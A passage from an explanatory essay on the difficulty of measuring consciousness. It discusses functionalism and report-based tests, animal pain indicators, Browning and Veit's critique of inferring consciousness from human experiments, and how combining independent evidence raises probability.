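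In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, a reply to an earlier version of Kleiner and Hoel's paper, Ganesh (2020) defends functionalist theories, which identify experiences by what they do. If an experience consists in performing a function, a replacement that preserves the function should preserve the experience. But if functionalists equate that function with reporting, their theory becomes untestable in the way Kleiner and Hoel describe.

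Kleiner and Hoel themselves see two other possibilities. Reports and internal data might depend loosely on each other, though Kleiner and Hoel know of no current theory that works this way. Or experience might change physical events in ways that physics alone does not predict, which is the premise of Kent's proposed search for deviations from quantum theory.

They believe temperature does not have this problem. A physicist can measure the motion of molecules and separately take a thermometer reading that depends on the temperature, whereas the physical state of a brain determines both the scan and the report. A physicalist can object that temperature is not separate from molecular motion either. If pain is a brain state, reports can depend on pain just as thermometer readings depend on temperature. That removes the contrast in principle, but the physicalist still has to find out which of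 the many brain states involved in a report is the pain.

### Measuring pain in animals

Most animals cannot talk about any feelings they may have evolved, but researchers can sometimes train them to use a substitute for speech. Fitch and colleagues describe monkeys that learned to hold down a button whenever they saw a face. When experimenters showed a face to one eye and a house to the other, the monkeys alternately held and released the button. People in the same situation say they see the face and the house in turn, and recorded brain activity is similar in both species.

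This is good evidence about monkeys, but it relies on their similarity to people. In general, researchers find a task that people can perform only when they are conscious of a stimulus, such as certain kinds of learning, and then see which animals can do it. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, object that this confuses *unconscious* processes, which occur in a creature that is conscious of other things, with *nonconscious* processes, which occur in a creature with no consciousness at all. Experiments on people can reveal the limits of unconscious processes, but a nonconscious animal might do the same task in another way.

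They compare this with trying to define life by studying corpses. Because dead bodies decompose and living ones do not, someone might take the absence of decomposition as a sign of life and conclude that rocks are alive. The opposite mistake is also possible. A practised driver can get home without remembering the journey, which makes it seem that a nonconscious creature could drive, but the driver may have needed consciousness to learn.

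Even an indicator that perfectly separated conscious from nonconscious people might not work for other species. Browning and Veit think it is reasonable to apply human indicators to animals with similar nervous systems and a shared evolutionary history, but with less confidence the more distantly related the animal is to us. Veit later made the same point about human evidence in general. For machines, which share neither our biology nor our ancestry, Browning and Veit think current indicators have no such justification.

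It is also hard to learn what consciousness requires by comparing species, because all known conscious creatures are related. Biologists once thought that eyes had evolved separately many times, but then found that very different eyes depend on the same gene, PAX6. Consciousness in octopuses and people might also have a common inherited basis. If so, a feature they share might be inherited from a common ancestor rather than necessary for consciousness.

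Michel has since criticised the use of human learning experiments to identify conscious animals. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes one of Michel's central claims but agrees that the inference from people to animals is doubtful. Mikhalevich's objection that researchers need to know which animals are conscious before they can test an indicator also applies here.

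Browning and Veit recommend combining several kinds of evidence that rest on different assumptions, such as avoidance of harm, certain kinds of learning and suitably complex nerve circuits. They do not conclude that measurement is impossible. Combined evidence is stronger when its parts are independent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that crabs feel pain, and crabs then pass three tests, each of which animals that feel pain are three times as likely to pass as animals that do not. If the tests are independent, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3, a probability of 75 per cent. If all three tests provide the same evidence, the odds rise only to 1/3, or 25 per cent. Browning and Veit think that nearly all current indicators share the assumption that nonconscious processes have the same limits as unconscious ones, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than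 it seems.
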